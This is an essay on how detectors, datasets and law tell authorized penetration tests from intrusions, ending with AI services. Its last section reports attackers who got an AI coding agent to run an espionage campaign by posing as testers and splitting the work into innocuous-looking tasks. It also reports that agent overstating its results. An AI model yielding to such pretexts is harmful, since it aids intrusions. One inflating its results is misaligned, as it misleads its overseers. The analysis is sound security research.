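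Real attacks are scarce in detection data because malicious activity is very rare in real logs and labeling it means reconstructing the whole attack, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating detection engineering using AI assisted synthetic attack logs generation* (2026). Microsoft proposes using AI to write realistic logs of attacks that nobody carried out. Privacy is another obstacle, because companies would have to remove identifying details from their logs before publishing them, according to *Analyzing the Usefulness of the DARPA OpTC Dataset* (Anjum, Iqbal and Hamelin, 2021).

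### Who carried out the attacks

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a series of exercises called Transparent Computing. According to *DARPA TC3*, a page in the German research group FKIE-CAD's catalogue of detection data, some teams built software to record what computers did, others tried to detect attacks, and an "Adversarial Challenge Team" attacked. *DARPA Transparent Computing Program Data Release* (Keromytis, 2018) announced the release of the third exercise's data "as-is", with no warranty that they were correct.

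DARPA's reports describe the attacks only in outline (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026, *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*). Researchers therefore had to work out which programs, files and connections to mark as malicious, and their lists differ greatly. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) compares two lists for one machine, CADETS, and one is almost 280 times as long as the other. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* adds 21 malicious items that the most complete earlier list lacked.

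A later DARPA exercise produced the Operationally Transparent Cyber (OpTC) data. Its network had 1,000 Windows computers, and FKIE-CAD notes that the published data cover 500 of them. Over three days, a red team took over machines, stole data and installed a malicious software update. Anjum and colleagues report that one company, Provatec, both played the red team and coordinated the test, so the attacks were clearly authorized. *End-To-End Anomaly Detection for Identifying Malicious Cyber Behavior through NLP-Based Log Embeddings* (2021) calls the attacks "various penetration tests against the network" but uses them to test a detector of malicious behavior.

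DARPA published a timeline of the OpTC attacks but did not label individual events. Its times often differ from those in the logs by some seconds, according to *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), so researchers have to check the matches by hand. In *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, Larroche (2026) compared ways of labeling the network connections. Marking every connection from a compromised machine as malicious gives about 25,000, but many of these are the machine's ordinary traffic. Marking only the connections made by known malicious programs and their offshoots gives 563. Larroche added others after inspecting the logs, for a total of 1,359.

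In 2015, Los Alamos National Laboratory released 58 days of logs from its own network. They record real work by its staff, so the background activity is far more realistic than OpTC's simulated activity. A red team made the malicious logons. The laboratory labeled some of them but warned that the red team had done more, so when a detector correctly flags an unlabeled action, it counts as a false alarm. All the labeled logons belong to a single simulated intrusion, and Larroche found that almost all of them start from the same computer.

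The CERT insider-threat data from Carnegie Mellon University simulate 18 months of logons, emails, file use and web browsing at an invented company. The data contain no real attacks, and the designers know which entries are malicious because they wrote the scenarios. The malicious insiders lack permission for what they do, but they behave as the designers imagined a guilty employee would. *Audit-LLM* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes one insider who visits WikiLeaks and another who downloads a keylogger after emailing complaints about work. A careful employee who steals only files she reads every day would be harder to simulate.

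| Data | What researchers counted | Total | Marked malicious | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Computing, CADETS, longer list | Programs, files and connections | 357,173 | 12,852 | 3.6% | Moon and colleagues |
| Transparent Computing, CADETS, shorter list | Programs, files and connections | 357,173 | 46 | 0.013% | Moon and colleagues |
| OpTC | Events | 17.4 billion | 292,367 | 0.0017% | Anjum and colleagues |
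| Los Alamos, 2015 | Events | 1.65 billion | 749 | 0.000045% | Anjum and colleagues |
| CERT, version 4.2 | Log entries | 32.8 million | 7,316 | 0.022% | Song and colleagues |
| CERT, version 5.2 | Log entries | 79.9 million | 10,306 | 0.013% | Song and colleagues |

The shares are not directly comparable, because one attack can produce a handful of logons but thousands of file and network events.

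### SLEUTH and the activity after the exercise

Hossain, Milajerdi and colleagues (2018) describe SLEUTH, a detector they entered in DARPA's Transparent Computing program. SLEUTH builds a graph of programs, files and connections. It gives each item one tag for how trustworthy its source is and another for how confidential its contents are, and passes the tags along as data move. It raises an alarm at steps that would serve an attacker's aims and that an outsider could have caused, such as a program from an unknown source starting to run or sending confidential data out of the network.

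The red team ran eight campaigns against Windows, Linux and FreeBSD machines. The records covered 358 hours and about 73 million events, of which on average over 99.9% were benign. Hossain and colleagues knew only the attackers' broad aims and had to submit their findings before they saw the details of the attacks. Their detector, SLEUTH, correctly identified 174 items involved in the attacks and missed two. In the largest campaign, it reduced 38.5 million events to a graph of 130 events. The red team said SLEUTH had also missed a few other attacks and items, though some of these were in data that Hossain and colleagues had not examined.

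In one campaign, somebody logged on to a FreeBSD machine with a valid account. Hossain and colleagues inferred from what the person did next that an attacker had stolen the credentials, though they acknowledged that the logs held no direct evidence of a theft. This was a sensible reading within the exercise, but the person belonged to a red team that had permission to be there.

The red team also reported that SLEUTH had wrongly included 21 items in another attack campaign. An investigation showed that nobody had switched off the recording at the end of the exercise, and the 21 items came from testing and administration done afterwards. Flagging the attack counted as a correct detection and flagging the later work counted as an error, although the owner had consented to both.

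Hossain and colleagues also ran SLEUTH on four of their own servers for several days while the servers installed software updates. SLEUTH raised no alarms, but only because they had added a rule to trust the official update program, which verifies each download. Without that rule, newly downloaded programs could have looked like an intruder's. SLEUTH would need a separate rule to trust tools that a tester had newly downloaded.

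### Audit-LLM and the simulated penetration tests

Song and colleagues built Audit-LLM, a system in which several AI agents examine logs to find insider threats. One agent divides the investigation into smaller questions, such as whether a person logged on unusually often. Another writes small programs to answer them, so the model does not have to read months of logs at once. Two more agents then reach separate verdicts and debate any disagreement. The main version used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now long out of date.

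On version 4.2 of the CERT data, Audit-LLM detected 95.8% of the malicious cases and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the harmless ones. Its precision was 94.3%. These figures imply that about 39% of the test cases were malicious, compared with 0.022% of the entries in the full data. If malicious cases were as rare as malicious entries, the same error rates would give a precision below 1%.

The researchers then tried Audit-LLM on 21 Linux machines that people used every day for product development. It detected all four kinds of penetration-test activity they simulated over five days: guessing passwords, inserting malicious content into web traffic, forging the credentials that websites use to recognize visitors, and listening in on the network.

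The trial has an advantage over the CERT data because it used machines with real users. But Song and colleagues don't report how often the system raised false alarms during the five days, or how many separate attempts it missed. A system that flagged everything would also have detected all four kinds. They counted each detection as a success for a system meant to find insider threats, even though they were running the activity themselves as a test. If the task had been to judge whether the owner had consented, labeling the activity malicious would have been wrong all four times.

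### What re-evaluations found

Newer detectors have high reported scores on the same data. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* describes one that found every attack in nine DARPA data sets except one campaign. Other work from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons to be cautious about scores on these data.

One problem is how researchers score detectors. Moon and colleagues examined 994 alarms that the detector ThreaTrace raised on the CADETS machine. Its reported precision was 0.938, but only seven of the alarms pointed to an item on ThreaTrace's own list of malicious items. The scoring method counted malicious items within two links of an alarm as detected and ignored false alarms close to a malicious item. They also inspected the code of nine detectors and found that four used the test's answers to choose a model or its settings.

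The staged attacks can also be too easy to spot. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs*, Liu, Inam and colleagues (2025) examined the Transparent Computing and OpTC data and two smaller collections. All four detectors they tried recognized harmless events more easily because the background activity was artificial, and malicious events more easily because the attacks were conspicuous.

Guerra and colleagues listed the program names and locations that appeared in the training data, then flagged everything else. On four Transparent Computing data sets, this list had a higher F1 than the learned detectors at their chosen alert thresholds. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of malicious programs found. The list's best F1 was only 0.273, but on that same data set a learned detector reached 0.623 after Guerra and colleagues lowered its threshold, so learning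 from behavior can help when the records are detailed enough.

Checking programs against a list of familiar ones can't show whether their use was authorized. The check would flag both a tester's new tool and a newly purchased backup program, but Guerra and colleagues warn that it could miss an intruder who uses programs already on the system ("living off the land").

Larroche re-tested three well-known detectors of lateral movement, an intruder's progress from one machine to another. Some earlier evaluations had left out harmless users or whole types of logon, which a defender could do only by already knowing where the attack was. When Larroche restored them, the best detector's average precision (its precision averaged over all possible shares of attacks caught) fell from about 32% to 0.09% on the Los Alamos data. On OpTC, the same detector's average precision fell from about 81% to 3.4%,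 and to 0.01% when only lateral movement counted.

These criticisms concern whether detectors can find the staged attacks. Even a perfect score would not show that a detector can tell authorized attacks from unauthorized ones. If a red team carried out every attack in the data, a detector that flags all attacks would get the same score as one that flags authorized attacks but misses attacks by real criminals.

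A good score on red-team data shows that a detector can separate those attacks from that network's ordinary activity. It is also some evidence that the detector would find real intruders who behave similarly, because red teams copy them. LLNL, a US government laboratory in California, offers data from a simulated network in which one of the labeled attacks is called "Volt Typhoon", after the Chinese hacking group. If the imitation is good, a detector that finds it might well find the real group.

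### Real intrusions and where to find them

Honeypots are one source of data on real intrusions. A honeypot is a decoy computer with no legitimate use, so its owner can treat almost any visit as unauthorized. The owner hopes to attract intruders but has not given them permission.

Most of what honeypots catch gives a company's analysts little trouble. *Towards Identifying Human Actions, Intent, and Severity of APT Attacks* (Chacon, McKeown and Macfarlane, 2020) cites a study of a honeypot open to the internet in which people were responsible for only 37 interactions, or 2.3%. The rest came from automated programs looking for any weak machine. Nobody does ordinary work on a honeypot, so its records also contain no administrator activity to compare with an attacker's. An intruder targeting a particular company may never connect to its honeypot at all.

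Chacon and colleagues placed a honeypot inside a private network and asked a professional penetration tester to behave like an advanced intruder. In about an hour and a half, he scanned the machine, found a fake username and password hidden in a web page, and tried them. He corrected a typing mistake, completed the email address, and later ran a program that tried more than a thousand variations. The researchers wrote that his use of the fake password "demonstrates clear intent to breach the security".

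The tester intended to get in because Chacon and colleagues had asked him to. Their experiment supports their claim that decoys can distinguish a person who reasons from an automated scan. But it used only one tester, and a thief would have left the same clues. The researchers acknowledge that a real attacker might behave differently, partly because they had told the tester which part of the network to examine.

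Incident responders investigate intrusions into real companies, but the evidence behind published incident reports almost never becomes public, according to *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), which studies the use of AI in threat reporting. The researchers therefore replayed five real campaigns, including attacks with the BlackSuit and Lynx ransomware, and had two analysts independently label the resulting records. The replays follow the intruders' documented steps, but researchers carried them out with permission. The replays probably also omit whatever the original reports left out, such as wrong turns and long pauses.

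Behavior recorded in artificial settings can be a poor guide to behavior in real ones. *Demystifying Behavior-Based Malware Detection at Endpoints* (2024) found that detectors trained on malicious programs in sandboxes, which are isolated test machines, worked poorly on computers in everyday use.

Responders' original records would be better, but they leave out intruders whom nobody detected. They probably overrepresent ransomware, because its operators reveal themselves to demand payment, and probably miss patient spies. Yang and colleagues had only eleven successful attacks to work with, all at one research center, which is too few to correct for these biases. However, responders can ask the owner whether anyone had permission, which is a great advantage of incident records.

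### The missing experiment

To find out whether behavior distinguishes testers from intruders, researchers need real examples of both from comparable networks. Security companies that both run penetration tests and respond to incidents may already have these examples. For each intrusion, researchers could look for a penetration test at a company of similar size, with similar logs, in which the tester started with the same kind of access. They should also include a period of ordinary administration from each network, since a monitor must recognize that too.

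The labels have to come from outside the traces. For a test, the organizers would use the signed rules of engagement and mark any action outside their scope as unauthorized. For an intrusion, they would ask the owner to confirm that nobody had consented to it.

The organizers would then remove anything other than behavior that reveals whether a trace is a test or an intrusion, including source addresses, accounts with names like "pentest01" and the names of a testing firm's computers. Both traces should stop at the same stage, such as the first use of an administrator account, so that a ransom demand doesn't reveal which one is the intrusion. The organizers could then check whether a simple program can distinguish the tests from the intrusions using only the log format and the size of each network. If it can, the matching has failed.

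The judges should include experienced analysts, existing detectors and current AI models, and none should see the labels. Each would separately estimate the probability that the trace shows an attack and the probability that the owner authorized the activity. A detector that learns from examples should be evaluated on activity from testing firms and criminal groups that were absent from its training data, because otherwise it might succeed by memorizing one firm's habits.

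If a judge is right about authorization 65% of the time across 200 tests and 200 intrusions, the margin of error is about five percentage points. The true accuracy is probably at least 60%, so the total variation distance between the two groups is probably at least 0.2. The organizers should also publish the false-alarm rate for each testing firm, not just the average. Using equal numbers of tests and intrusions makes the comparison easier, but doesn't reflect how rare intrusions are at a real company.

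After the judges have recorded their answers, they would see the context, a folder of documents for each trace, and answer again. Intrusions need folders too, because otherwise the presence of a folder would reveal the answer. Some intrusions should fall on days when the company had booked a test, and some tests should come with expired rules of engagement. The change in accuracy between the two rounds would measure how much the context helped.

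In the last condition, imitation, skilled testers would play thieves on a copy of a company network, because nobody can ask criminals to take part. The organizers would tell them how the judges decide and pay a bonus to anyone who steals the data while passing as a tester. MITRE (2025) describes a precedent for assigning such roles, a hacking contest run for an American intelligence research program called ReSCIND. Participants read a "cover story" before attacking small simulated networks, and the stories framed the task in ways meant to reveal biases in the attackers' decisions. Here, the organizers could use such stories to assign participants at random to play a tester or a thief, so that any difference in behavior would come from the goal and not from the person's training.

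All these players would have permission, so their results must stay separate from those for real intrusions. The results would show how well an intruder can imitate a tester, but not how often criminals try it. Suppose the judges were right 75% of the time about real cases but only 55% of the time about the imitators. A company could then use behavior to help catch careless intruders, but it should not close an alert just because the activity looks like a test.

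## How the law infers intent and authorization

A prosecutor in a computer break-in case usually has to prove that the access was unauthorized and that the accused had the required state of mind, such as knowing they lacked permission. These two elements need different evidence, though detection data seldom separate them. A signed contract can prove that the owner consented without showing what the tester intended to do with the files. A ransom note is good evidence of intent and makes consent very unlikely, but it doesn't identify who had the right to consent.

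### The American law after Van Buren

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, or CFAA. One provision makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by deliberately accessing it "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". It covers any computer connected to the internet. An outsider with no right to use a computer acts without authorization. A person exceeds authorized access by using permitted access to obtain or alter information that he is "not entitled so to obtain or alter".

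In 2021 the Supreme Court considered whether a bad purpose is enough to exceed authorized access. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had used his valid logon to look up license plate information for personal profit, although his department allowed officers to use the database only for police work. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the case depended on the meaning of the word "so". The government argued that a person is entitled "so" to obtain information only if he has a right to it in those circumstances, which would include his reason for looking. Van Buren argued that the word refers only to obtaining it by computer.

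Six of the nine justices agreed with Van Buren. On their reading, a user who is allowed to open a folder does not break this law by opening it for a forbidden purpose, but he may break it by opening a folder that is off limits to him. Justice Thomas, dissenting, compared the case to trespass on land, where permission to enter for one purpose does not cover another.

An accountant who is allowed to read the finance folder therefore doesn't commit this offense by reading it in order to sell the contents. Other laws, including those on trade secrets and wire fraud, may still apply to her, and a separate part of the CFAA covers intentional damage.

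The Court described access as a gate that is either up or down, but in a footnote it left open whether contracts and policies can close the gate or only technical barriers such as passwords can. This matters to penetration testers because many of their limits exist only in writing. Suppose a tester opens a payroll database that her rules of engagement exclude but no password protects. She has broken her contract, and if a written rule can close the gate, she may also have committed a federal crime. If only technical barriers can, she probably has not broken this law.

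Limits on methods and hours are even less like the Court's example of folders. If a tester's rules allow one password attempt per hour and she makes two, she has gone beyond what the client agreed to but has not necessarily entered a forbidden area. A monitor that enforced the rules of engagement would therefore flag some actions that this part of the CFAA may not cover.

### The British law

British law comes closer to treating authorization as consent from someone entitled to give it. Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offense for a person to cause a computer to do something with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorized. Access is unauthorized if the person has no right to control access "of the kind in question" and has no consent from anyone who does.

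The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) prosecutes most serious crime in England and Wales. According to its guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, the accused must know that the access is unauthorized to be guilty of a section 1 offense; recklessness about permission is not enough. In *Allison*, an employee who was allowed to use certain client accounts opened others and passed the data to people who forged credit cards. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that her access fell within section 1, but that an employee is guilty only if the employer has clearly defined the limits of her authority. Prosecutors therefore look at the employment contract, spoken advice and the ordinary practice of the office.

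In the other case, *Bignell*, two police officers asked a computer operator to look up information for their private use. They committed no section 1 offense. The House of Lords later suggested that this may have been because the operator, who did not know their purpose, had stayed within his own authority by answering a request in the proper form. The officers may therefore have escaped liability because someone else ran the search, unlike Van Buren, who escaped it for a similar search because of the meaning of one word.

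The two laws may give different answers in cases where the trace would be the same.

| Case | American access offense | British section 1 offense |
|---|---|---|
| An accountant reads files she may open, in order to sell them | No | Depends on how clearly her employer limited her access |
| A tester opens a payroll database that her contract excludes | Unsettled if no technical barrier stops her | Yes, if she knows it is excluded |
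| A tester keeps reading files after her contract ends | Unsettled if her logon still works | Yes, if she knows her permission has ended |
| A tester relies on a letter from a manager with no right to sign it | Probably not, because the access must be intentional | No, because she doesn't know she lacks permission |

British law also has a more serious offense, under section 3, for people who impair a computer or its data. The accused must know that the act is unauthorized, but need only be reckless about the damage. A tester who carelessly crashes a server during permitted work may have to answer to her client, but she has not committed this offense.

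### Inferring a state of mind

Courts can't directly observe what a person knew or intended, so they infer it from what the person did and said. How someone uses stolen information is often the clearest evidence. Charles Brown, whose case the CPS summarizes, got into other people's bank accounts, changed their details online and impersonated the account holders to obtain new cards and PINs. Those steps would make it hard to argue that he had been testing the bank's security.

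Concealment can suggest that a person knew the access was forbidden. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) tells prosecutors to consider how skillfully suspects hid their identity, and whether money was their main aim, when deciding whether a prosecution is in the public interest. Prosecutors reach that question only once they have enough evidence. Concealment is much weaker evidence against a red team, because the contract can show a court that the client asked the team to hide.

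Courts also infer intent from the natural consequences of an act. Someone who runs a command that erases a database probably meant to erase it. But American and English law limit this inference. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The Supreme Court held the instruction unconstitutional because jurors could have thought they had to find intent or that the accused had to disprove it. Under England's Criminal Justice Act 1967, jurors don't have to infer intent just because a result was natural and probable, and they must consider all the evidence. An automatic rule that treated every mass deletion as malicious would make the kind of presumption these laws forbid in a criminal trial.

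### Terry Childs, an administrator with valid access

Terry Childs was the principal network engineer in San Francisco's technology department. He built and ran FiberWAN, a network that came to serve more than 65 city departments, and from the spring of 2007 he was the only person who could administer it. The California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013) describes how a jury convicted him of a computer crime even though his access was valid.

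Many of Childs's technical decisions had a possible innocent explanation. He kept settings in memory that is erased when the power goes off, and said this would stop somebody with physical access from obtaining them. When an official at one agency objected, Childs suggested disabling the password recovery feature instead, and both the official and Childs's manager agreed. After a fire cut power to some equipment, he installed modems so that he could restore it remotely. The modems also let him enter the network without leaving a record.

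On July 9, 2008, his managers told him that he was being moved to other work and asked for the passwords. He falsely said that he no longer had access, then gave passwords that didn't work while city staff listened on a speakerphone, ready to test them. He had changed the password that morning, and the day before he had disabled the ports that engineers could have used to recover control. He also said that no backup settings existed, although he had them in his bag at the meeting. The city could not administer its own network until July 21, when he gave the passwords and backups to the mayor through his lawyer.

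The network kept running during those twelve days, and Childs argued that he had done no harm. He testified that he was protecting it from managers who were careless about security. Prosecutors replied that he had not cited security when he made the decisions or when he refused to hand over the passwords. They also pointed out that he had filed network details with a copyright application, which made them available to the public. They argued that he wanted to make himself impossible to fire. He had told a coworker, "I have the keys to the kingdom", which he later described as a joke about his skill.

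After a six-month trial, the jury found that he had knowingly and without permission disrupted or denied computer services to an authorized user. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison, and he later had to pay more than $1.4 million in restitution. On appeal, he argued that the offense applied only to outside hackers. The court disagreed because this offense, unlike some others in the same California statute, does not mention access without permission. The statute protects employees whose acts are reasonably necessary for their work, but the court did not read this as exempting every employee.

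Prosecution witnesses said that keeping the only copy of the network's settings in temporary memory risked losing them in a power cut. An automatic check could have reported this risk months before the meeting, but it would also have flagged an administrator who made the same choice in good faith. Much of the evidence about the defendant's purpose came from what he told people, and his refusal to give up the passwords would not have appeared in any network log.

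### Burglary tools and hacking tools

Criminal law dealt with dual-use objects long before software existed. A crowbar is useful to both builders and burglars, so laws on burglary tools usually require proof of purpose. In Iowa, it is a crime to possess a tool with intent to use it in a burglary. England's offense of "going equipped" covers people who are away from home with an article for use in burglary or theft. If the article was made or adapted for that use, the Theft Act 1968 treats having it as evidence of the person's purpose. For an ordinary screwdriver, the prosecution needs other evidence, such as the hour, the place or a false explanation.

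Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act applies similar reasoning to programs and data. It criminalizes making or supplying an article intending it to be used for computer crime, supplying one believing it is likely to be used that way, and obtaining one intending to use it that way. The Crown Prosecution Service says that possession alone is not an offense. It asks prosecutors to consider whether the program was developed solely for computer crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, whether many people use it lawfully, and how the suspect's use compares with its original purpose.

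The answers to these questions would favor Nmap, the network-mapping program, and count against a program designed only to steal bank passwords. ARTEX is a harder case because both testers and criminals use it. The CPS also considers whether a supplier sent a program to a closed, vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly, as ARTEX's developer did. An open release makes misuse easier, but it doesn't prove what the developer believed.

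The *Police and Justice Act 2006* created the tools offense, which covers supplying a tool in the belief that it is likely to be misused. According to the Act's official notes, prosecutors who bring this charge against someone who distributes many copies must prove their case about a particular copy. A general belief that some share of a thousand downloads will go to criminals is therefore probably not enough. A monitor deciding which alerts to check can reasonably consider what share of a program's users are criminals, but that share would be poor evidence for accusing any one of them.

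### Honest mistakes about permission

Someone who honestly but wrongly believes she has permission is not guilty under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, because she doesn't know that her access is unauthorized. An example is a tester who trusts a letter from a manager who had no authority to grant access. Her belief doesn't create consent, so the access is still unauthorized.

If an offense requires actual knowledge that access was unauthorized, a tester's mistaken belief that she had permission doesn't have to be reasonable. But the less reasonable the belief, the harder it is to persuade a jury that she held it. A tester who can produce the letter that appeared to authorize the test, her emails to the manager and her notes of the planning call will be easier to believe than one who says that a stranger in a bar gave her permission.

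Childs argued that his managers were not "authorized users" because they lacked the skill to run the network, and that if he was wrong, his mistake was reasonable and he lacked criminal intent. The jury convicted him. His claim of mistake was weaker than the tester's because he knew who his managers were and what they had asked him to do, and disputed only whether they deserved access.

### The Iowa courthouse

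In the Iowa courthouse case, people who agreed on the main facts disagreed about who could authorize the break-in. The two testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, worked for Coalfire, a security firm hired by the state's judicial branch. Their court filing, published by The Civil Rights Lawyer as *Statement of Facts* (2026), lists the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel among the buildings covered by the request. In their *Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), they write that the client had specifically asked for covert entry after hours. At another building, a state trooper had come across them, checked their authorization and let them continue.

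In the early hours of September 11, 2019, the testers found a courthouse door unlocked. They closed it and then got past it to document its weaknesses, which set off the alarm. They stayed to wait for the police. Six officers from two agencies came, checked the testers' identities and their reason for being there, and told them they were free to go. The testers remained to answer questions and give security advice.

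Sheriff Chad Leonard then arrived and spent less than a minute with the testers before deciding to send them to jail, according to a press release by their lawyer (The Civil Rights Lawyer, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, 2026). Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports his objection that he controlled the courthouse and only he could authorize such work.

ITPro's *Pen testers arrested after breaking into courthouse that hired them* reports that the two testers were charged with third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools. Burglary in Iowa requires intent to commit a felony, assault or theft inside the building. The tools charge also required intent to commit burglary, so carrying lock-opening equipment was little evidence of that crime if the men had come to write a report. The testers say the sheriff did not tell the magistrate that the state had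 hired them, and that she later said she would probably have released them if she had known.

The client made matters worse. Its administrators confirmed that they had hired Coalfire to "attempt unauthorised access to court records through various means", using "unauthorised" for work they had requested. But they said they had not intended or expected anyone to force a way into a building, and they apologized to the county. KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins* reports that an independent investigation found "disagreements and confusion" about the contracts, and that the chief justice of Iowa's Supreme Court issued new rules for testing.

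The sheriff denied that the judicial branch could consent to a break-in at a county building, and the judicial branch denied that it had meant to consent to one. No recording of the night could settle either question, so the answers had to come from the contract, the people who negotiated it and the law on who controls a county courthouse.

Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass, which does not require an intent to steal, and then dropped them. Announcing the dismissal, Coalfire (2020) said that both the sheriff and its own staff had intended to protect the public. The company and the county both hoped that the judicial branch would help them avoid similar problems. By then the company was no longer disputing anyone's motives with the county, but Leonard still maintained that the testers had acted illegally.

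Dallas County settled with the two men for $600,000 on January 21, 2026, more than six years after the arrests. Their lawyer called the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the judicial branch. The testers write that the settlement confirms their work was authorized. The payment is substantial for a wrongful arrest claim, but the men received it in return for dropping their lawsuit, so the settlement did not produce a ruling on who could authorize a break-in at the courthouse.

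### Research without the owner's permission

Some security researchers look for flaws in systems without the owners' permission. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. The researcher must also try to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve security.

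This policy considers purpose and care rather than consent, so a stranger who breaks into a company's server and carefully reports the flaw may qualify, although the access is still unauthorized. Calling the work research is not enough. Finding flaws to extort money from the owners, for example, is not good faith (Legal News, 2022). Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing charges, and must inform the deputy attorney general if the specialists advise against charging.

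The policy offers limited protection because it covers only federal charges. The digital rights group EFF, in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022), notes that companies can still sue researchers and states can still prosecute them under their own laws. The policy would not have helped the Iowa testers, who faced state charges.

Britain has been considering a statutory defense for security researchers. Campaigners have argued since January 2020 that the Computer Misuse Act puts legitimate security work at risk, according to a timeline in Computer Weekly. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at protection for researchers who "meet certain safeguards", as CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025) reports. The following May, the government announced plans to amend the act.

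People briefed on those plans told reporters that the safeguards were very strict. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the defense would cover only scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, without confirming that it was real. They would also have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. Only about 300 people had that accreditation, or 0.4% of the country's nearly 70,000 cybersecurity workers. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

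Most of these conditions would be fairly easy to check, since a log could show whether somebody went beyond scanning and a register could show whether they were accredited. The American policy, by contrast, requires a judgment about good faith. But the British plan would achieve this clarity by excluding most of the people it was supposed to help. The government was reportedly worried that a broader defense would give criminals legal cover. The industry replied that countries with less restrictive laws, including France and Germany, had not reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals.

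The British proposal would also require researchers to carry out tests personally, and according to The Record it did not address AI agents that test systems on their own. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the research-policy group Disclose.io, finds a similar gap in the United States, where none of the ten state bills it examines on advanced AI protects security research done with AI. The bills regulate AI developers, not researchers. A Michigan bill, for example, would require large developers to plan for "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A cautious developer might respond by restricting authorized testers too, because a model can produce much the same commands when helping them as when helping an attacker.

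### What a monitor can borrow from the courts

Courts can reach better-informed decisions than a monitor because they can hear witnesses, demand documents and take months over one case. They still make mistakes, and their decisions usually come too late to stop an intrusion. Childs's appeal ended more than five years after his managers asked for the passwords, while a monitor may have seconds to decide whether to let a command run.

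The standard of proof should differ too. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because a wrongful conviction does great harm. A simple formula shows how the costs of mistakes affect the probability at which it makes sense to act:

threshold = cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly doing nothing)

Courts don't put a number on reasonable doubt, but the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is a 10 ÷ 11 probability of guilt, or about 91%. If missing an intrusion is twenty times as bad as pausing an innocent tester's connection, the threshold for a pause is a 1 ÷ 21 probability of intrusion, or about 5%. A 17% chance that someone seen collecting passwords is an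 intruder would then justify pausing her connection, but not treating her as a criminal.

Protecting a system often requires establishing only that the person entitled to consent has not done so, without settling harder questions that courts face, such as whether the user meant harm. The tester with the invalid letter is innocent, but she is still on another company's servers, and her connection should be cut whether or not she knows it. Intent matters more when the company decides whom to dismiss, sue or report to the police.

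The most useful practice to borrow from the law is probably asking questions whose answers can be checked. Childs's managers could test his passwords as soon as he gave them, which was better evidence than any impression of his honesty. An analyst can likewise ask an unknown user which firm she works for, then call that firm and the client on numbers obtained independently. The officers in Iowa made a similar check within one night. It established that the testers were telling the truth about who had hired them, but it did not establish whether their client had the right to let them into the building.

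## AI services and users who say they are penetration testers

When a user asks an AI model for help breaking into a server, the company that runs the model can rarely check the user's story as the officers at the Iowa courthouse did. It can read the conversation and, if the model works as an agent, its tool calls (the commands and requests it sends to other programs). But the company seldom has the contract for the test, and it may not know who owns the server.

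Suppose a user tells an AI service that she is a penetration tester and asks for a way into a payroll server. Refusing delays legitimate work if she is telling the truth, but helping her contributes to a break-in if she is lying. Her claim is weak evidence because anyone can type it, and if attackers make it as often as testers do, it doesn't help tell them apart.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

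Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who successfully posed as penetration testers. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

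The operators got Claude to help by claiming that they worked for legitimate security firms and were using it for defensive tests. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scanning to breaking in, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. They gave Claude this work as separate technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself. The group mostly used freely available penetration-testing tools, so the names of its programs would not have identified it as an attacker either.

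Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. It writes that the attack's persistence eventually triggered detection, but that the false story had worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign. At its busiest, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations a second. In the ten days after detection, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

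Speed and persistence are good evidence of automation but not of missing consent, since a testing firm with thirty clients could also run an AI agent around the clock. The agent also sorted stolen records by their intelligence value, which is stronger evidence of missing consent because a tester's client would have little reason to pay for it, but by then the group already had the records. The organizations could have said whether they had ordered a test, though Anthropic does not report their replies.

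Claude also overstated its results, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The provider therefore couldn't fully rely on its record of the conversation to learn what had happened on the victims' networks.

### Classifying the request

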